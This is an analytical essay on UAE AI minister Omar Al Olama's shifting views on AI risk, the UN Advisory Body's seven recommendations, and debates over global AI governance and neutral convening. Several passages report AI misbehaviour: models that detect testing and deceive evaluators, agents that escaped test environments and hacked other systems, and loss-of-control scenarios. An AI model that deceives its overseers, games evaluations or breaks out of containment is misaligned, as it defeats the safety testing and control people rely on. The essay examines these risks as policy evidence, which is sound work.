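His other large concern is concentrated power. In July 2026 he spoke in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue, the UN meeting of all member states on AI governance. The National (2026) quoted his warning that AI must be open to "the many ... not just the few" to avoid becoming tyrannical. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* reported that he also argued people should judge AI by who benefits from it rather than how powerful it becomes. Wide access keeps a few companies or states from monopolising AI, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse a dangerous model.

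### How his view has changed since 2023

In May 2023 Al Olama said that AI needed the same level of oversight as weapons-grade uranium. He argued that even the best safeguards at home would not be enough, because a mistake in China, the United States or Britain would "harm our people", according to Competition Policy International. That September he told journalists that he saw AI in neither a positive nor a negative light, according to Dubai Media Office's *Omar Sultan Al Olama urges media to harness the potential*.

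In a speech in October 2023, Al Olama warned of a "big catastrophe" and called AI's power "unlike anything we've seen before", Cabral reported. But in the same speech he said that none of this was a reason to be scared, according to Arab News' *Generative AI should not be feared despite risks* (2023). In November he told Al-Monitor (2023) that fear might be playing too big a part in the debate, and Hetzner reported that he warned overregulation would have grave and lasting consequences.

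His emphasis has kept shifting since. In October 2024 he said governments must set boundaries or risk losing control of AI (Alomar, 2024, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*). Six months later he described the UAE's approach as acceleration and asked for every new company in the country to be "AI-first" (Economy Middle East, *Dubai AI Week*).

He has consistently refused to side with either the optimists or the pessimists, but his estimate of AI's power seems to have fallen. His comparison of AI with uranium makes sense only if AI could do damage on the scale of a bomb, whereas in 2026 he thought people were exaggerating its abilities. Those abilities grew enormously in between, so new technical evidence is unlikely to explain the change. Three years of warnings without a catastrophe may have made him more relaxed. The UAE has also invested far more in AI since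 2023, including in the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and a minister who promotes such projects has reason to dislike talk of disaster. His audience matters too, since he sounded much more worried when the subject was weapons.

### The case for greater alarm

The UN's Scientific Panel, 40 experts who report on the evidence about AI, is much more worried than Al Olama. In June 2026 it warned that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", either through deliberate misuse or on its own, according to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The Panel also found that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt.

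Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair and a pioneer of modern AI, explained part of the reasoning at the Global Dialogue. He saw no sign of progress slowing, and said tests had shown that the most advanced models can recognise when they are being tested and can deceive people. This undermines safety testing, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass, and its developers would learn of the problem after release.

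In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped the closed-off computer systems used to test them and had hacked other systems, Reuters reported that December. Most accounts of how people could lose control of AI include such an escape as an early step, though it is far from a takeover.

In July 2026, 1,171 researchers and managers at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter expressing the same concern, according to the Arabic news site Alaan. They wrote that AI already writes much of their companies' code under human supervision, and that they feared it could reach a point where it improves itself faster than people can understand or control the results. Because competition pushes every company and government to go faster, they asked the United States to join an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing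 AI if that becomes necessary. Al Olama's refusal to slow AI does not answer their request, because a government could help develop those means without using them now.

*'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the people who build AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%.

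Other estimates vary widely:

| Who gave the estimate | Typical (median) estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 by Grace and colleagues | 5% | Extinction or something similarly bad |
| AI specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament | 3% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Forecasters with strong records, in the same tournament | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |

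The last figure is the best numerical support for Al Olama's calm. All of these numbers are personal judgements, because there are no past human extinctions to base them on, and both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026. But even if Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the chance would still be 1%, and no government would accept that risk from a power station.

Some critics think that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption hides the harm that data centres and military AI already do, while executives grow rich. Self-interest is a good reason to discount executives' warnings, but it is a weak objection to warnings from employees who give up well-paid jobs to make them.

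### Are AI's abilities exaggerated?

Al Olama made two claims to CNBC, one about what AI can do and one about its effects so far. The second is easier to defend: a 2026 analysis in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East found that productivity gains from AI had yet to spread beyond the technology sector. Slow adoption can explain that even if the systems are very capable, because organisations take years to change how they work.

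Recent events count against the first claim. On 28 September 2026, ten days before Al Bayan's report, OpenAI halted the rollout of an advanced model over security concerns, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Altman Unveils ‘Always-On’ AI Agent After OpenAI Shelves Another Model* (2026). A company has little reason to hold back a product it could sell unless it thinks the danger is real. The UAE's policy is also hard to reconcile with his scepticism. The government plans to run half of its operations with AI agents by 2028, so it must think they are very capable. He could reply that an agent able to renew a trade licence may still be far from able to threaten humanity.

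Full technical reports on the escaped agents would help to settle this. His scepticism would be somewhat more credible if the agents got out through a careless configuration, but much less credible if they defeated defences that would have stopped a skilled human attacker.

### Could lawsuits deter a catastrophe?

Accountability often means paying for damage afterwards. Benioff had this in mind when he told the industry to regulate itself or get sued (Herrera, 2026, *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*). The threat of a lawsuit works when a company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. It therefore has only a hundredth of the incentive it should have to be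 careful. Liability gives it no incentive to prevent extinction, because no court or claimant would be left.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, and companies would have to insure themselves against the larger risk. Companies would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe left no one to compensate. The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first, and on judges being able to estimate how much worse they could have been.

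Al Olama's argument would be much stronger if he said which duties apply before release. A large damages award over an incident like the agents' escapes would be evidence that liability can do more than its critics expect. So would insurers agreeing to cover catastrophic AI risk and charging safer companies less. If insurers refuse to cover it, the case for licences or compulsory testing grows.

### Does low risk now mean low risk later?

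The evaluation organisation METR published the best recent evidence for Al Olama's view in October 2026. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct.

METR's reason for judging the risk low gives him less comfort. It relied mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and that protection disappears as models improve. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk but feared extinction within a decade. Those views are consistent if Hubinger expects later models to be far more capable.

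Al Olama could therefore be right about current AI in 2026 but wrong by 2030. His case would be stronger if evaluators found that much more capable models still posed little risk because they reliably did what their developers intended. Evaluators would need methods that work even when a model detects that it is being tested, such as reading its internal activity. If more capable models instead broke their limits more often, or hid it better, governments would need a way to slow development before the next generation arrived.

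## The UN Advisory Body and who should govern AI globally

Slowing AI down, or even testing it to a common standard, would require governments to cooperate, because a company that dislikes one country's rules can build its models in another. Al Olama has worked on this problem at the UN Advisory Body, where he was one of 39 members, and at the World Government Summit in Dubai, where he is one of the hosts.

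### How the Advisory Body worked

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023 for twelve months to analyse the international governance of AI and recommend improvements. Under its terms of reference, annexed to its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body was to submit a first report by the end of 2023 and a second by 31 August 2024. The second could include detailed plans for a new international agency.

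Reports give the membership as 38 or 39 because the terms of reference provided for 38 members and a "member Secretary". The final list has 39 names, including Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, whose office ran the secretariat. The members came from 33 countries, and Guterres chose them from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

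The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, academics from China and Russia, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. All members served in a personal capacity and did not represent their employers or governments. The final report reflected a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

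The members split into working groups on opportunities, risks and governance, and published an interim report in December 2023. The following month, Manyika said at the *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body* that they had held about 400 meetings in a little over two months. Members from poorer countries tended to be optimistic about AI but worried about being left out. Some members wanted to start with long-term risks and others with current ones. The members also argued about whether to copy an existing institution, such as the UN's climate panel or its nuclear agency, and agreed to first work out which functions the world needed.

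In May 2024 UN staff surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries for the Advisory Body, and 71% were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become much more serious or widespread within 18 months. They worried most about damage to the integrity of information and about states using AI in war, and least about AI systems acting or interacting in ways nobody intended. The UN found these experts largely through its own networks and asked only about the next 18 months, so their answers are weak evidence about the long-term danger, though they fit the final report's emphasis on near-term problems.

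### Seven recommendations and their results

The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024. Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) welcomed the work as a chance for the UN to lead coordination in a fragmented field. The table lists the seven recommendations. Much of the information on results comes from speeches by Guterres and Gill at the first Global Dialogue, as recorded in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening plenary.

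| Recommendation | Purpose | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report regularly on the evidence about AI | In operation, with 40 members; first report in July 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Bring all governments together twice a year | In operation, but once a year; next meeting in New York in May 2027 |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards | Partial; international standards bodies opened a shared database in 2025 |
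| Capacity development network | Link training centres and share computing power and data | Taking shape; more than 20 states had nominated centres by July 2026 |
| Global fund | Pay for computing, data and skills in poorer countries | A proposal; in July 2026 Guterres promised to send his recommendations to the General Assembly shortly |
| Data framework | Agree principles for the data that trains AI | No framework; a UN working group is discussing data governance |
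| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six | No separate office; Gill's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does part of the work |

Three days after the final report came out, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) describes the recommendations as an inspiration for the compact. By September, though, diplomats had been negotiating the compact for months, so the Advisory Body probably influenced it mostly through the interim report and briefings for governments.

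Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the details. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for both the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly approved the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Panel describes evidence and does not recommend policies. Both the Panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI.

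Governments moved fastest on the two proposals that cost little and are not binding. The fund, which needs substantial government money, has progressed much less.

### The agency that the members did not propose

Although the terms of reference invited plans for an international AI agency, the members did not recommend one. They concluded that nobody had yet justified an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also doubted the common comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, because its inspectors look for weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while the members expected AI weapons to be cheap and easy to hide.

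They did describe what might change their minds: AI systems that nobody can trace to an owner, signs of "superintelligence", or the prospect of systems that nobody can control or contain. They warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, any response might come too late.

The first trigger looks closer than it did in 2024, now that AI agents have escaped from their test environments. The members wanted governments to voluntarily share information about serious incidents at the Dialogue. A full account of those escapes at the New York meeting would be a good test of whether voluntary sharing can work.

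### Al Olama's part

There is little public record of what Al Olama did as a member. At the January 2024 press event in Davos, he praised the UN's "very pragmatic approach" and said that earlier discussions had been relevant only to certain companies or parts of the world. The following month he spoke about the Advisory Body's work at the World Governments Summit, with Gill, Artigas and Philip Thigo, an adviser to Kenya's government. The summit's *Responsible AI* (2024) dates the session to 13 February. The Advisory Body counted the summit among its consultations.

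The session covered responsible governance and access for developing countries, according to HiDubai Focus' *UAE's Artificial Intelligence Office Inaugurates 'BRAIN Forum' at WGS* (2024), a reprint of the state news agency's report. The report does not attribute any separate view to Al Olama. Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* says that he and both co-chairs also spoke at a UN event on digital policy.

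None of this shows that he wrote or changed a recommendation, and the final report does not credit recommendations to individual members. The recommendation most closely linked to him is the Scientific Panel. About five years before the Advisory Body first met, the UAE's national strategy had called for an international panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But France and Canada announced a plan for a similar panel in December 2018, so the idea was not unique to him.

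When Guterres selected him, Al Olama said the choice reflected the UAE's leading position in AI, according to The National's *UAE minister Omar Al Olama to serve on UN's high-level AI Advisory* (2023). In Zawya's version of the statement, he credited the country's "wise leadership". Crediting the country fits poorly with the terms of his membership, since the UN had appointed him as an individual. But the claim had some basis, because member states could nominate candidates, the UN wanted geographic balance, and it listed him by his government post.

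Members of the Advisory Body served in a personal capacity, which is meant to leave them free to disagree with their governments. A serving minister like Al Olama can hardly do that in public, and the executives from Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar problem with their employers. Al Olama's role was clearer at the Global Dialogue in July 2026, where he represented the UAE's president, as Al Bayan reported.

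### A Switzerland for AI

Al Olama said "the world needs a convener" for global AI governance in New Delhi in February 2026, on the same panel where he defended gradual restriction. He recalled that when he became minister, nobody talked about keeping AI knowledge secret or forming rival groups, and said that powerful language models had changed this. He argued that countries could meet in places like Switzerland to discuss nuclear weapons even at the height of the Cold War, and that the UAE could play that role for AI.

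He also wanted countries with no voice in the debate, such as those of Latin America and the Caribbean, to be heard. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he complained that only 20 or 25 countries had taken part in the G20's meetings and the Hiroshima process, talks on advanced AI that the G7 began.

Guterres had similarly warned in Davos against leaving AI to a "club of rich countries". Artigas said in UN News' *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI* that all earlier discussions had taken place among a few companies and governments in the Global North.

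The UN Advisory Body examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them, including 48 of the 54 in Africa. Every G7 member had joined all seven. The count omits UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, so it measures exclusion from smaller initiatives rather than from all international discussion of AI. The UAE is not among the 118 because it signed one of the seven, the Bletchley Declaration, in 2023.

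The comparison with Switzerland makes the host sound more important than it was. Diplomats negotiated much of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in Geneva in the 1960s, but they succeeded because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A convener can help rivals reach an agreement they already partly want, but it can't do much if one of them would rather race. Switzerland also belonged to neither alliance, and it still competes for this work, having hosted the first Global Dialogue.

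### The speech in Geneva

More than 170 countries sent delegates to the Dialogue. Each minister had three minutes before the microphone switched off, so most could do little more than state a position.

In his three minutes on 6 July 2026, Al Olama said that people are called merciful or tyrannical because of the decisions they make, and that AI now makes decisions too. He took three protections against tyranny from history. The first was the separation of power, by which he meant wide access to AI. The second was decentralisation, and he mentioned UAE investment in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America. The third was an independent judiciary, so that institutions like the UN could be "the custodians of where it takes us", according to the UN transcript.

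The analogy is loose, because separation of powers normally lets one part of a government stop another, and access to a chatbot does not let anyone stop its maker. The judiciary is the most demanding of his three protections, because a court can bind the parties before it. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can bind anyone, and he did not propose an institution that could. The principle is also awkward for the UAE, given Freedom House's findings about its courts.

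Al Bayan, using the state news agency's report, gave a rather different account of the speech. In it, Al Olama urged governments to move from regulating technology to governing its impact and outcomes, and from models to whole systems that involve governments, industries and society, and he described the UAE's plans for agentic government and AI-assisted lawmaking. None of these passages is in the UN transcript. The agency may have used a longer written text, so its report is better evidence of UAE policy than of what he told the delegates.

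Shifting regulation from AI models to their outcomes would change who governs AI. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models, so rules about models depend heavily on those two countries. Any government can regulate outcomes, which occur in hospitals, schools and offices everywhere. This is attractive to a small state, and it would also spare the UAE's American suppliers from international rules about what they build. Like gradual restriction, regulating outcomes works badly for irreversible harm.

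### The summit in Dubai

The UAE has tried to act as a convener mainly through the World Government Summit. In February 2018, four months after Al Olama's appointment, the summit hosted the first Global Governance of AI Roundtable, and it hosted a second in 2019. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, helped organise both. The roundtables brought together officials, researchers and company staff to discuss how countries might govern AI jointly, well before ChatGPT made this a common subject for ministers.

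By 2024 the AI programme had become more commercial. The AI Office's forum on responsible AI included the session on the Advisory Body, but most of the other speakers that HiDubai Focus named came from companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In one session Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed "myths and misconceptions" about AI, particularly fears of an apocalypse.

The summit expected 140 government delegations that year, far more than the G20 has. There, a minister from a small country can meet the people who make the products and share experience with other governments. But participants take on no obligations, and the summit is a poor place to negotiate limits on companies because they supply so many of the speakers.

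### Binding limits or bilateral deals

Some governments want more than a forum for discussion. In Geneva, Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, said states must be ready to make binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short, and gave military AI as an example. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, called for enforceable rules, with audits and remedies, that apply across borders. At the UN in September 2025, the journalist Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair of the Scientific Panel, announced a public appeal for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026.

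The argument for binding limits on the most capable systems is that their dangers cross borders. If one country tests models strictly and another does not, the strict country loses business and remains exposed to the other's mistakes. A treaty would remove that disadvantage if governments could check compliance. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could look for. Checking how people use a finished model is much harder, because anyone who has a copy can run it in private. Al Olama accepts part of this argument, since he wants the major powers to agree on rules for AI weapons, but in New Delhi and Geneva he did not ask for inspections or limits on civilian models.

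A treaty of this kind would achieve little without the United States, whose government prefers deals with chosen partners. In New Delhi, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the American AI partnership with the UAE a "template for many more to come". He also promoted Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on secure supply chains for AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, another White House official, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

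Bilateral deals are quick to make and can contain precise duties, such as the UAE's promise to stop American technology from reaching other countries. But they favour states that have money, energy or minerals to offer. A country such as Lesotho has little to trade for advanced chips and would mostly have to accept terms set by others.

### Could the UAE be a neutral host?

Al Olama's Swiss comparison implies that the UAE is neutral, though he did not say so in New Delhi. There are good reasons to doubt its neutrality. The country's AI investments and its Abu Dhabi campus already tie it to American companies, and it has joined Pax Silica. A Chinese delegate might well ask whether such a host would allow a frank debate about American export controls.

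Other countries want the role too. At the same plenary in Geneva, China's minister invited everyone to a conference in Shanghai later that month. Saudi Arabia's minister offered his country as "your partner of choice", and Qatar's announced a global coalition on AI. If each of them forms its own group of partners, they will create the silos that Al Olama warned about.

He answers that the UAE shares what it has. He said in New Delhi that the country had once been a "have-not" and so understood the need to give back, and that it had helped build data centres and teach AI skills in Africa and Latin America. This is better evidence of generosity or good business than of neutrality.

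A better argument is that a host needs both sides to trust it only for the task at hand. The UAE has brokered exchanges of thousands of prisoners between Russia and Ukraine while remaining a close partner of the United States. El Salvador was not disqualified by its ties to the United States either. Its ambassador co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, and its vice-president told the same meeting that the country had recently joined Pax Silica.

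The closest precedent is COP28, the UN climate conference that Dubai hosted in 2023. The head of Abu Dhabi's state oil company presided over it, which critics called a conflict of interest. The final agreement was still the first from such a conference to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. UN procedures limited how far the host could serve its own interests, because the other states had to accept the agenda and the outcome. The World Government Summit has no such limit, because its organisers choose the topics and speakers.

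The UAE could therefore show neutrality most convincingly by giving up some control. It could let a committee with American, Chinese and African members set the agenda for an AI meeting, and publish who paid for it. If the United States and China both kept sending officials with authority to negotiate, that would be strong evidence of neutrality, because they have the most to lose from a biased host. Critics of the UAE's surveillance would need to be able to attend and speak without fear of arrest. The hardest test would be a result that hurt the UAE's suppliers, such as a common testing rule that delayed an American model UAE ministries were waiting to use.
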